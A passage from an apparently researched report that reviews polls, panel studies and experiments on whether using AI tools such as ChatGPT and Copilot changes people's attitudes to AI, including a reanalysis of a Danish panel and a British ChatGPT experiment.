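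By the second wave, 45 per cent of respondents had tried ChatGPT. If trying it made people more accepting of AI in general, average acceptance should have risen, unless something else lowered it. But the researchers asked about ChatGPT only in 2023, so nobody can calculate how acceptance changed among people who went on to use it. Any benefit of experience is also less likely to show up in the seven decisions, because they are so different from what most people do with ChatGPT.

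The Swiss survey waves cover roughly the months when concern jumped in the United States. Because they end there, they cannot show whether acceptance later recovered. A Danish panel study, which questioned the same people repeatedly, also found that attitudes became more negative.

*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to the question about concern and excitement from 25 countries, but only for 2025, so it does not show a trend. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, compared with about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Because Americans are among the most worried people surveyed, their trend may be a poor guide to other countries. In the same survey, people who used the internet less often were particularly likely to be concerned, which is consistent with the gaps between users and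 non-users found elsewhere.

### When people change groups

As AI spreads, the group of people who use it changes, and this can make opinion appear to worsen when nobody has changed their mind. In a hypothetical population of 100 people, 33 use AI and 67 do not. Fifteen of the users view AI favourably, as do 10 of the non-users. Then 16 non-users start using it, including 4 who already viewed it favourably. The favourable share falls from 45% to 39% among users and from 15% to 12% among non-users, but stays at 25% overall.

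| | Users | Favourable users | Non-users | Favourable non-users | Favourable in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 33 | 15 (45%) | 67 | 10 (15%) | 25 |
| After | 49 | 19 (39%) | 51 | 6 (12%) | 25 |

Favourable opinion has fallen by 6 points among users and 3 among non-users because some non-users have started using AI. These newcomers, 25 per cent of whom are favourable, were less keen than the early users but keener than those who remained non-users, so their move lowered both averages. A newspaper could truthfully report that opinion had worsened even among AI users, but this would not show that individual users had turned against it.

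The mix of people who use AI has probably changed as use spread. The first people to try ChatGPT in late 2022 were surely keener on technology than those who started in 2026 because AI appeared in their office software. A decline in enthusiasm among users between two surveys therefore doesn't show that using AI disappointed anyone.

People moving between groups cannot explain a fall in the total, though. The 25 favourable people in the example are the same 25 before and after, whichever group they belong to. The total can fall only if some people become less favourable or if different people make up the population. Deaths, births and migration are far too slow to shift opinion by 14 points in eight months. The American rise in concern and the Swiss fall in acceptance are both figures for the whole population, so apart from sampling error they must be real changes of mind.

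Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* breaks down the change in concern by how much people had heard about AI. Between December 2022 and August 2023, concern rose by 16 points among Americans who had heard a lot, by 19 points among those who had heard a little, and by 14 points among all adults. Over the same period, the group who had heard a lot grew from 26 to 33 per cent of adults. Some of the rise within each group may therefore come from people moving between groups, but the 14-point rise among all adults cannot.

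### What else could have soured opinion

News coverage is the most obvious alternative explanation, because it reached people faster than the tools did. Baumann and colleagues searched a database of 187 Swiss news outlets and found that the share of articles mentioning AI had tripled. Parliamentary business about AI also grew sharply. The researchers think stories about chatbots inventing facts, biased systems and other failures probably made people more sceptical. But they counted articles without analysing their tone, so they can't show that coverage became more negative.

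The American data support part of this account. Concern rose in the months when many people first heard a lot about AI. But people who had heard a lot were less concerned than those who had heard a little, both before the rise (31 against 39 per cent) and after it (47 against 58). If each extra story made readers more worried, those who had heard a lot should have been more concerned. Coverage could still have lowered opinion in both groups, since people already interested in AI may have followed the news more closely and started with a more favourable view.

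In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) tested how people react to news about AI by giving 1,491 Americans three short passages about progress in language, medicine and dating. Some, chosen at random, read about AI advances, such as an algorithm that detects cervical cancer, and the rest read about scientific advances that did not involve AI. People trusted the AI advances less. The difference was smallest in medicine and largest in dating, where the AI passage described romance with chatbots. Because every participant read about some kind of advance, the experiment can't show whether reading about AI lowers trust in it.

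Worry about jobs is a better explanation for what has happened since 2024 than for the jump in 2023. McClain and Park found that 71 per cent of Americans in 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. The changes line up by age:

| Change from 2024 to 2026, in points | Expect fewer jobs | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
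| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The more a group's fears for jobs grew, the more its general concern about AI grew. With only four groups, this could be a coincidence, and general pessimism about AI might lead people to expect job losses, rather than result from that expectation. Still, it makes sense that adults under 30, many of whom are looking for their first proper job, would respond most to news about hiring.

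Job fears, too, may come either from news, such as reports of layoffs, or from experience, such as watching a chatbot do part of one's own work. Hartley and colleagues found more fear among people who use AI heavily at work, as the job-threat theory predicts. If using AI caused that fear, the spread of use caused some of the souring of attitudes.

People may also resent AI they did not choose. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* found that 79 per cent of Americans had seen adverts in the past 30 days that looked AI-made. Forty-nine per cent viewed this use of AI negatively and 19 per cent positively. Gottfried and colleagues report that six in ten adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and that another tenth are not sure whether they do. Kennedy and colleagues report that the share who want more control over how AI is used in their lives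 rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 61 per cent in 2025, and that 57 per cent said they had little or no control.

One possible explanation for why attitudes fell as personal use rose is that unwanted contact with AI grew faster than welcome contact. Someone who chooses to use ChatGPT twice a week might see dozens of AI images they never asked for in the same period. But if unwanted AI were the main cause, more people should have noticed AI in their lives, and Quinnipiac University polls did not find this. The share of Americans who said AI affected their day-to-day lives a lot was 21 per cent in both April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who said it did not affect them at all went from 14 to 17 per cent.

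Party politics has also moved opinion, although the national total has stayed flat. Pew Research Center found that concern about AI fell by 9 points among Republicans between 2023 and 2025 and rose from 46 to 51 per cent among Democrats. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points to 74 per cent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 per cent. Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 is a more likely reason for these opposite shifts than experience with chatbots, because supporters of the two parties use chatbots at almost the same rate.

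Finally, the AI that people are judging has changed. The definition that Baumann and colleagues gave respondents in both years mentioned voice assistants, self-driving cars and facial recognition, but not chatbots. By 2023 many Swiss respondents must have thought of ChatGPT anyway. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans in February 2026 which kind of AI first came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction. Someone who was relaxed about film recommendations in 2021 may still be, even if they are worried in 2026 about software that writes, codes and imitates voices.

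## Studies that follow the same people

In a panel study, researchers question the same people at least twice, so they can see whether the people who started using AI were the ones whose opinions changed. National polls could not show this. If the first round takes place before anyone has used the tool, researchers also learn what future users thought at the start.

If users were just as favourable before they tried a chatbot, trying it did not make them favourable. It may still have kept them from becoming less favourable, if similar people were growing more negative at the time. Researchers therefore also need to know how opinion changed among people who did not use the chatbot.

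Even a panel study cannot rule out confounders that arise between survey rounds, such as a new job that leads someone both to use AI and to view it more favorably.

### The Danish panel

The largest panel on this question comes from Denmark. Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed 5,899 people in spring 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and again in 2024. Both times they asked whether the benefits of using AI in healthcare outweigh the risks. People could answer that the benefits were greater, the two were equal, the risks were greater, or they didn't know. In 2024 the researchers also asked whether people had used ChatGPT.

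The idea for the study came from patients and relatives who advise a Danish diabetes clinic, some of whom said that trying ChatGPT had changed their view of AI. The researchers expected the biggest effect among people who had been unsure about AI, and they published their analysis plan in advance. They drew the sample from an existing health survey that deliberately included many people with diabetes, so 49 per cent had the disease. The average age was 65.

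By 2024, 1,195 people (20 per cent) had used ChatGPT, though only 155 of them used it often. Opinion had worsened across the panel, as it had in the wider public. The share who saw mainly benefits fell from 40 to 35 per cent, and the share who saw mainly risks doubled to 6.7 per cent.

Isaksen and colleagues then compared users and non-users who had given the same answer in 2022. Among people who had been unsure, 29 per cent of users (65 of 226) moved to "benefits", compared with 14 per cent of non-users (272 of 2,010). Among people who had answered "benefits", 71 per cent of users and 52 per cent of non-users gave that answer again.

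The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, and weighted the answers to match the region's population. Among people who had been unsure, the odds of moving to "benefits" instead of staying unsure were 3.21 times as high for users as for non-users (confidence interval 2.34 to 4.40). Users who had started with a definite opinion were also less likely than non-users to become unsure. Among people who had answered "benefits", users' odds of moving to "don't know" were 0.32 times those of non-users.

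Education was a stronger predictor than ChatGPT use. The odds ratio for moving from "don't know" to "benefits" was 8.03 for people with more than 15 years of education, compared with those who had less than 10. Isaksen and colleagues say they could not rule out confounders such as news coverage or contact with other AI tools, but they conclude that using ChatGPT "mitigated" the decline in favourable opinion and recommend giving the public more contact with useful AI.

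### The gap that existed before ChatGPT

Isaksen and colleagues also published how many users and non-users gave each answer in each year, which allows a simpler test. If using ChatGPT made people more favourable, the gap between the two groups should have grown after ChatGPT came out. The percentages in the table are this report's own unweighted calculations from those counts, and the changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

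| Answer | Users, 2022 | Users, 2024 | Change | Non-users, 2022 | Non-users, 2024 | Change | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits greater | 61.5 | 55.7 | −5.8 | 35.1 | 29.3 | −5.8 | 0.0 |
| Equal | 16.9 | 19.9 | +3.0 | 18.7 | 19.0 | +0.3 | +2.7 |
| Risks greater | 2.7 | 7.2 | +4.5 | 3.5 | 6.6 | +3.1 | +1.4 |
| Don't know | 18.9 | 17.2 | −1.8 | 42.7 | 45.1 | +2.3 | −4.1 |

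In the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, people who would use it by 2024 ("users") were already 26.4 points more likely than the others to see mainly benefits. The gap was the same in 2024. Surveying these people only in 2024 would have revealed a large difference between users and non-users, but not that all of it predated ChatGPT.

The last column is the difference-in-differences, which is the change among users minus the change among non-users. For "benefits" it is zero, with a margin of sampling error of about 3.4 points. Favourable opinion fell equally in both groups, so on this measure using ChatGPT did not mitigate the decline.

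The rest of the table does support the claim that use reduced uncertainty, since "don't know" became less common among users and more common among non-users. But relative to non-users, users moved towards "equal" and "risks", not towards "benefits". When Isaksen and colleagues ran their model without weights, they similarly found that users who had been unsure were more likely to move to each of the three definite answers, including "risks" (odds ratio 2.35). Trying ChatGPT may help people make up their minds about AI without making them like it.

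### How both results can be right

Among people who were unsure at first, users were twice as likely as non-users to become favourable, but users as a group did not become more favourable relative to non-users. Both calculations are correct. The odds ratio compares users and non-users who gave the same first answer, while the difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed overall.

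The two comparisons can disagree because survey answers are unstable. Among non-users in the Danish panel, 784 people answered "benefits" in 2022 but not in 2024, and 513 did the reverse. Some of them must have changed their minds, but others probably had no settled view and chose whichever answer seemed right that day.

Suppose that ChatGPT changes nobody's mind, and that a panel contains 200 people who will go on to use it and 200 who will not. In each group, half hold firm views and give the same answer in both years, while the other half, the waverers, decide afresh each year. Among the future users, 60 per cent of the firm half and 60 per cent of the waverers say "benefits" in any given year. Among the others, both figures are 30 per cent.

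In 2022, 120 future users and 60 other people answer "benefits". The totals are the same in 2024, so the difference-in-differences is correctly zero.

Of the people who did not say "benefits" in 2022, 80 are future users and 140 are not. Half of each group are waverers, so there are 40 waverers among the future users and 70 among the others. In 2024, 60 per cent of the 40 (24 people) and 30 per cent of the 70 (21 people) say "benefits". This means that 30 per cent of all 80 future users have moved to "benefits", compared with 15 per cent of the 140 others. The odds ratio is 2.4, although ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

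These percentages are almost the same as the Danish ones, 29 and 14 per cent. The unadjusted, unweighted Danish odds ratio for moving to "benefits" rather than giving any other answer is 2.6.

When people are unsure, their first answer is partly chance, and their second tends to move back towards what is normal for their group. Future users already viewed AI more favourably as a group. A future user who answered "don't know" in 2022 was therefore more likely to usually lean towards AI, and would probably have moved back to "benefits" even without ChatGPT.

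Statisticians call this Lord's paradox, after Frederic Lord, who described it in 1967. In his example, male students weigh the same on average in June as in September, and so do female students. Yet among men and women who weighed the same in September, the men are heavier on average in June, because each person's weight tends to move towards the average for their sex.

### What each method assumes

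Comparing users and non-users who gave the same first answer assumes that, without ChatGPT, their later opinions would also have been the same. Isaksen and colleagues made this more plausible by adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes. But they did not measure interest in technology, which probably affects both who tries ChatGPT and how people's opinions change.

In 2022 the researchers did not ask the question of people who had never heard of AI, and counted them as unsure. The "don't know" category therefore also included both these people and those who had read about AI but could not decide. The two groups probably differed in how likely they were to try ChatGPT or to become favourable towards AI.

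Under this assumption, without ChatGPT the 1,195 users would have moved between answers at the same rates as non-users with the same starting answer (counting "equal" and "risks" as one), and about 39 per cent of them would have said "benefits" in 2024. The actual figure was 56 per cent, so before any adjustment this method puts the effect of ChatGPT at about 16 points. The assumption also implies that, without ChatGPT, the users' lead over non-users would have shrunk from 26 points to about 10 in two years. This is odd, because differences rooted in education and outlook rarely fade that quickly.

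Difference-in-differences assumes that, without ChatGPT, favourable opinion would have fallen by the same number of points in both groups. Unstable individual answers matter much less here because they average out across a group. But the assumption could still be wrong. If both groups would have lost the same proportion of their supporters, the favourable share among users would have fallen to about 51 per cent, and ChatGPT would have raised that share by roughly 4 points. If better-educated people would have kept their views anyway, as Baumann and colleagues suggest happened in Switzerland, ChatGPT may have made users less favourable.

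Isaksen and colleagues did not record when people first used ChatGPT. If people became more positive about AI in 2023 for some other reason and then tried ChatGPT, that change would appear as an effect of use with both methods.

The difference-in-differences seems the better estimate, because the two groups were so far apart in 2022 and so many people changed their answers. ChatGPT use probably changed the share of people who see mainly benefits by a few points at most, in either direction. Weighting could alter this, since the panel was much older than the general population. The result also concerns light use of one general chatbot and opinions about medicine, which most ChatGPT sessions do little to inform. The effect on opinions about chatbots themselves could well be larger.

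### A Copilot trial in a transport department

The Danish panel did not record whether people used ChatGPT at work or at home, and many of them had probably retired, as their average age was 65. The closest study of exposure at work is a trial at the North Carolina Department of Transportation, which has about 11,000 employees. In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026) surveyed 175 of them before they received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, and again in their eighth week of using it. Beforehand, 81 per cent had little or no experience with Copilot.

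Participants took a compulsory one- to two-hour course before they got access to Copilot, and weekly training followed. The department told them to check everything Copilot produced and to keep it away from confidential data. Shoghli and colleagues removed people who gave the same answer to every question, which left 124 who had completed both surveys. Scores run from 1 to 5.

| Average score | Before | Week 8 | Change |
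|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.85 | 3.62 | −0.23 |
| Ease of use | 3.60 | 3.69 | +0.09 |
| Intention to use | 3.80 | 3.88 | +0.08 |
| Trust | 3.20 | 3.24 | +0.04 |

Only the fall in perceived usefulness was statistically significant. Shoghli and colleagues explain it with the expectation-confirmation model, which Anol Bhattacherjee proposed in 2001. In this model, people decide whether to keep using a system based on how well their experience matches their expectations. The staff apparently expected more from Copilot than they got. The model would then predict weaker intentions to keep using it, but intentions did not fall.

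The fall is hard to interpret because the wording of the questions changed. Before the trial, staff rated predictions such as "Using Microsoft 365 Copilot will improve my job performance". In week 8 the researchers asked about actual experience instead. A planner who expected to save two hours a day and saved one would give a lower score in week 8, even though Copilot had helped her a lot.

The study also had no comparison group. The department could have put the same questions to some of the thousands of employees without Copilot. Comparing how the two groups' answers changed would have shown how much of the shift was due to the trial. Without that comparison, a general loss of enthusiasm for AI among state employees would look the same as disappointment with Copilot. The effect of using the tool also can't be separated from that of the training.

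Shoghli and colleagues used a clustering method to sort staff into three groups by their initial scores: 35 Skeptics, 70 who were Cautiously Positive, and 19 Champions. By week 8, 40 per cent of the Skeptics had moved up to the middle group, and 68 per cent of the Champions had moved down one or two groups. Champions' average score for usefulness fell from 4.75 to 3.95, while Skeptics' stayed at 3.05. Trust rose from 2.61 to 2.84 among Skeptics and fell from 4.22 to 3.53 among Champions.

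People with extreme first scores tend to drift towards the middle even when nothing has changed, for the same reason that waverers do, so this pattern may not mean that fans and critics learned how good the tool really is. Nine people also moved up from the middle group to become Champions, partly replacing the 13 who left.

The spread of scores is a better test, because scores should have become more similar if staff had converged on a shared view of Copilot. The standard deviation went from 0.71 before the trial to 0.73 after it for usefulness, and from 0.77 to 0.74 for trust. Staff disagreed about as much after eight weeks of use as before, so most of the movement towards the middle is probably drift. Differences between jobs could also have kept opinions apart, because Copilot may suit someone who summarises meetings better than someone who works with spreadsheets.

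The staff's worries changed more than their scores did. Across the whole sample, the share concerned about accuracy fell from about 74 to 44 per cent, and about privacy from about 56 to 23 per cent. Concern about jobs and skills rose from about 17 to 44 per cent. The job-threat theory predicts such a rise among people who see AI do parts of their own work. But the category also includes fear of losing skills or relying too much on the tool, and the training may have prompted some of these worries.

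### Who changes their mind after a few days

Experience with AI should matter most for people who have had little of it. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, by Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), gives this idea some support. They studied 22 developers at the software company SAP in California for four days. On the first and last days, the developers did assigned tasks with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant distinct from the office tool in North Carolina. In between, they kept a record of their normal work.

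Afterwards, 12 of the 22 said the study had affected how they viewed generative AI, nine said it had not, and one was neutral. Those who reported a change had used generative AI less beforehand and rated themselves as less skilled with it, but they had spent about as long in the profession as the rest. Several who reported no change said they already used such tools regularly. Five of the 12 did not say how their view had changed. Most of the others described finding new uses or using the tools more.

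This is weaker evidence than a before-and-after comparison because the researchers asked people at the end whether they had changed, and did not measure the change itself. People who have just spent four days in a study of AI may feel they should have learned something from it. In addition, 16 of the 22 participants were satisfied with generative AI at the start and none was dissatisfied, so the study could not show how experience affects people who dislike it.

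The developers' work records suggest that their views did not simply reflect the results they got with AI. They rated development work as more mentally demanding when they used AI (4.72 versus 4.14) and rated their productivity about the same with and without it. They may have chosen AI for harder tasks, but most would not have learned from those four days that AI made them faster.

### Doctors and patients

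Isaksen and colleagues mention two small before-and-after studies in medicine with opposite results. One surveyed doctors who treat emergency patients before and three months after their hospital introduced AI that looks for fractures in X-rays. The 47 who answered both times agreed more strongly afterwards that AI reduced missed injuries, with their average rising from 1.28 to 1.94 on a scale from −3 to 3. They also disagreed more strongly that AI could replace the radiologist's report, the reverse of what the job-threat theory predicts.

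The other study, *Changes in patient perceptions regarding ChatGPT-written explanations on lifestyle modifications* (2023), surveyed 24 South Korean patients with urinary stones before and after they read ChatGPT's advice on avoiding new stones. According to Isaksen and colleagues, the patients' attitudes became more negative.

The difference may come from each group's role. The doctors used the system for months, could compare its findings with their own reading of each X-ray, and could overrule it. The patients read one text that somebody else had obtained for them, and had little means of checking it. If so, professional exposure was more favourable than personal exposure here mainly because the doctors had control and expertise. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also differ in country, tool, length and questions, and neither had a comparison group. Isaksen and colleagues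 conclude, more modestly, that the quality of the experience probably matters.

### Growing dependence, fading opinions

People may come to rely on AI without coming to like it. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed 114 US adults for 14 months. All had taken part in a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024, in which some used a chatbot every day for social and emotional conversations and the others carried on as usual. The researchers questioned them before the experiment, just after it, and again in August 2025.

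| Average score | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Positive attitudes (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

Dependence rose but stayed close to the bottom of the scale, and only 41 per cent of people scored higher at the end than at the start. Positive and negative attitudes both weakened, with almost all of the change coming in the year after the experiment. Negative attitudes weakened slightly more, so the balance of opinion was a little more favourable than at the start.

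The weakening of both attitudes is hard to explain if one overall feeling drives views of risk and benefit, since the two should then move in opposite directions. It also does not fit the mere exposure effect, in which familiarity increases liking. A simpler explanation is that AI became ordinary. People may stop having strong feelings about a tool they use every week, just as few people have them about search engines. But repeated surveys can also make people answer with less care, which would pull scores towards the middle of the scale and make both attitudes look weaker.

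Everyone in this panel had experience with AI, so there are no non-users to compare them with. Suh and colleagues add that they could not separate changes in the people from the large changes in the AI systems during the year.

A year after the original experiment, the 69 people who had used a chatbot daily for five weeks averaged 3.71 on positive attitudes, against 3.55 for the other 45, and 3.21 against 3.11 on negative attitudes. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a lasting effect of moderate size.

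These panels don't allow a clean comparison of AI use at work and in private life. The transport staff used an office assistant under their employer's rules, the Danes used ChatGPT for whatever they liked, and many of Suh and colleagues' participants had spent five weeks discussing their feelings with a chatbot. In a better panel, researchers would ask participants in every round about their use at work, their use in private life and their attitudes. They could then compare people who started using AI only at work with those who started only at home and those who did not start.

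### Who stays and who leaves

Panel studies lose members over time, and the loss can look like a change of opinion. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), an interview study about AI in museums, started with 23 people in 2023 and had 19 left in 2026. Its only two collection researchers withdrew before the 2025 round, and one had been among the strongest critics of AI. The paper warns that their departure may have made the group seem less resistant in later years.

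The same paper raises the problem of panel conditioning, in which taking part in a study changes people's answers. Someone who expects an interview about AI every year may pay more attention to AI, or may start to tell a tidy story of personal growth. This could also have happened to the SAP developers, one of whom said the study had made them reflect more on a tool they already used.

Suh and colleagues lost 35 of 149 people before the last round. Those who left were younger and more impulsive, and 74 per cent had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47 per cent of those who stayed. They may also have used AI more at the start, although that difference could have been due to chance. The people most likely to develop a troubled relationship with AI were therefore probably underrepresented at the end, so the study could have underestimated the rise in dependence.

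In North Carolina, 42 of the 175 employees did not complete the second survey. Shoghli and colleagues found no significant differences between the initial scores of those who left and those who stayed, and concluded that the drop-out was largely random, but the comparison is weak evidence for that. Those who left had rated Copilot's usefulness slightly higher (3.97 against 3.82), and with 42 people the test could have missed a gap twice that size. The comparison also can't show what happened after the first survey. If an employee began with average hopes, gave up on Copilot in week 3 and ignored the final questionnaire, their initial scores would look typical, but their missing answers would still bias the result.

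A study can also have several rounds without following the same people. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times in about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The share using AI daily rose from 52 to 96 per cent. But all the respondents were volunteers, and some left between rounds while others joined. If keen users were more willing to join a survey about AI, that share could have risen even if nobody's habits had changed.

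The Danish panel is much bigger, but it consists of volunteers too. Of the 90,854 people invited to the original health survey, 14 per cent agreed to further contact, and fewer than half of those answered in both 2022 and 2024, which leaves about one in fifteen of the people invited. Isaksen and colleagues' weights correct for age, sex, education and diabetes, but not for interest in technology or willingness to answer surveys. The comparison of changes depends on whether people whose opinion of AI had worsened were more likely to stop answering, and whether this differed between users and non-users. If disappointed users left more often than disappointed non-users, the true effect of ChatGPT on favourable opinion would be below zero.

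## Experiments that give people AI to use

In the Danish panel, the people who went on to use ChatGPT already thought better of AI before ChatGPT came out. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who uses the tool, so that the two groups differ beforehand only by chance.

### What random assignment settles

In the earlier example of 100 women, 50 curious about technology and 50 wary of it, the chatbot users were more favourable only because curious women were more likely to choose the chatbot. If a researcher instead tosses a coin to decide whether each woman uses the chatbot, each group gets about 25 curious women and 25 wary ones. About half of each group is then favourable, and the gap disappears. This works even if the researcher doesn't know who is curious or that curiosity matters.

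With 500 people in each group, chance alone can still easily produce a gap of up to about 6 percentage points in answers to a yes-or-no question, so most experiments will miss small effects.

Even with random assignment, the exposure in these experiments is a poor substitute for ordinary use at home or at work. Most experiments last an hour or less, and the researchers pick the task. At home, people ask a chatbot about whatever interests them and stop when it bores them. Employees may use an AI tool for months, with a manager checking the results.

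The participants are also volunteers. Random assignment divides them fairly between the groups, but people who refuse to use AI rarely sign up for a study of it, and they are the people governments most want to win over. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to hear. Someone who has just used ChatGPT at the researchers' request may feel it would be rude to call AI dangerous. The comparison group does not cancel this out, because its members received a different instruction and may have guessed differently.

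Some participants also ignore their assignment. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) allowed some students to use AI while they studied and forbade it to the rest, but only about 70 per cent of those allowed to use it did. Dropping the other 30 per cent would have reintroduced self-selection, so the researchers compared everyone who had permission with everyone who did not. Permission raised scores on a test taken immediately afterwards by 7.2 percentage points. If permission had no effect on the students who did not use AI, it raised the scores of those who did by about 10.4 points.

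### ChatGPT for three office tasks

Haslberger and colleagues ran the experiment that bears most directly on attitudes. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults through the polling company YouGov. They encouraged a randomly chosen 504 to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it.

Participants first improved a rude, badly spelled email about a dispute at work. They then judged how persuasive two texts were, one for and one against a universal basic income, and answered three questions about a difficult passage adapted from an American law school admission test. The survey took about 28 minutes. To keep people trying, the researchers paid a bonus to the best tenth of each group.

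The researchers registered their predictions in advance. They expected people who used ChatGPT to be more afraid of losing their jobs, in line with the job-threat theory, to view AI more negatively, and to want more help from the state.

| Statement | Agree, without ChatGPT (%) | Effect of ChatGPT (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology will probably replace me in my job within five years | 19.1 | −2.7 | ±4.7 |
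| I will probably lose my job to someone better with technology | 9.2 | +0.2 | ±3.5 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7 | +8.8 | ±5.7 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9 | +7.5 | ±6.1 |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6 | −8.3 | ±5.9 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8 | −10.2 | ±6.1 |

Fear for one's own job did not change, and views of AI improved on all four measures, so two of the three predictions were wrong. This makes it unlikely that the researchers wrote the questions to get the answers they expected. The table uses the regression results from Haslberger and colleagues, whose text gives slightly lower ranges of 5 to 8 points for benefits and 7 to 10 for threat and limits.

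This is the best evidence so far that using AI can itself improve attitudes, but the effect is modest compared with the gaps in polls. In the Tony Blair Institute's survey, people who used AI weekly at work were 30 percentage points less likely than non-users to see it as a risk to society. Half an hour with ChatGPT moved opinion by about a third as much, though the comparison is loose because the questions and samples differ.

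### How far the result carries

Everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, but only 5,350 of the 34,211 people YouGov asked in the spring of 2023 had one. Two thirds of the final sample were men and nearly four fifths had a degree. Only 30 per cent used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23 per cent never used it. Haslberger and colleagues argue that using account holders makes their estimates cautious, because the comparison group already knew what ChatGPT could do and complete novices might be more impressed. But people who open an account in a product's first months are also the most likely to enjoy it, and someone who had avoided ChatGPT on principle might come away annoyed.

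The comparison group is also a problem, because its members had ChatGPT accounts but were told not to use them. The researchers did not measure anyone's views beforehand, so the 8-point gaps could come partly from people who resented the ban and rated AI lower. In a pre-test, the researchers tried telling some people nothing about AI, but dropped that version because those people gave poorer answers and many used ChatGPT anyway.

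The free-text answers only weakly support the improvement. At the end, participants wrote a few lines about what matters most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market. Software that scores the tone of text rated the two groups' answers as equally and mildly positive. The question was about jobs rather than AI in general, so a real change in general attitudes might not show up in the answers. The researchers removed 37 answers from the ChatGPT group and one from the other group because ChatGPT had probably written them.

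Participants answered the questions straight after the tasks, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted even a week. The date matters even more for the finding on job fear, because ChatGPT was only eight months old and few employers had built it into anyone's work. The researchers accept in the University of St.Gallen's statement about the study, *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), that people may come to feel more at risk as AI improves and companies use it more widely. Hartley and colleagues did find more fear among people who used AI heavily at work, in surveys that ran from late 2024 to 2026. Both results can be true if a brief trial reassures people but long use in their own job does not, or if the later models are more frightening.

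### Liking AI and still wanting more retraining

The prediction about social policy held up. People who used ChatGPT supported government training for anyone who wants new skills by 0.21 points more on a five-point scale. Support for a guaranteed job and for a decent standard of living for the unemployed rose by 0.14 and 0.13 points, but both increases could be due to chance. ChatGPT users also placed themselves a third of a point further left on an eleven-point scale of political views.

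Oddly, people wanted more protection even though they had become no more afraid for their jobs. Haslberger and colleagues favour their rival explanation, that users feel safe themselves but worry about other workers. They call it "sociotropic" because it rests on concern for society. They did not register this explanation in advance or ask participants how worried they were about other people's jobs.

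Haslberger and colleagues' own text analysis is evidence against the idea that using ChatGPT made people anxious for others. They used a statistical model to sort the free-text answers into three themes: help for people who lose their jobs, ethics and safety, and the limitations of current AI. Anxiety for others should have led people who had used ChatGPT to write more about job losses, but they wrote slightly less about them and slightly more about AI's limitations. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people were less worried that help would be needed on a large scale, which is hard to reconcile with their wanting more of it.

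The average also hides differences between groups that look much more like the standard theory:

| Group | Expect to lose job to a more skilled person: without → with ChatGPT (%) | What happened to support for help from the state |
|---|---|---|
| No degree | 6 → 14 | Job guarantee up 0.45 |
| Degree | 11 → 8 | Job guarantee unchanged |
| Men | 8 → 10 | Unemployment support up 0.28 |
| Women | 13 → 7 | Unemployment support down 0.29 |

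In each pair, the group that became more afraid for itself wanted more help and the group that became less afraid did not, as the risk-insurance framework predicts. But the groups are small. Only 213 participants had no degree, so the rise from 6 to 14 per cent amounts to about nine people, and the change among men could be due to chance. Graduates also became keener on state-funded training without becoming more afraid, which the concern-for-others account explains better, so the experiment does not show which account is right.

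The second task might also have contributed. Participants had just weighed the arguments for a universal basic income, half of them with ChatGPT's help. If its answers favoured a basic income, they could have increased support for the welfare state. But support for the unemployed, the item closest to a basic income, changed least, so this is probably not the main reason.

Haslberger and colleagues narrowed the abstract for the version published in the *Journal of European Public Policy* in 2025. They kept the findings that exposure does not raise perceived risk and that it strengthens support for "activating" policies such as retraining, but dropped the statements that users became more positive about AI and more left-wing. They had not withdrawn the finding of better attitudes, since it still appears in the St.Gallen statement. A later project, which Haslberger describes in *How Do People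 Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, compares the influence of expert forecasts with that of personal encounters with AI among 3,000 people in each of the United States and Germany.

### AI tools in online discussions

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) built a discussion site similar to Reddit for *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* and put 680 Americans on it in groups of five. Each group discussed cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each.

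The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of five versions of the site. One had no AI. The other four offered a chat assistant, ready-made replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation. Participants answered the same questions about AI on social media before and after using the site. Unlike the British study, this one has both a baseline and a group without AI tools.

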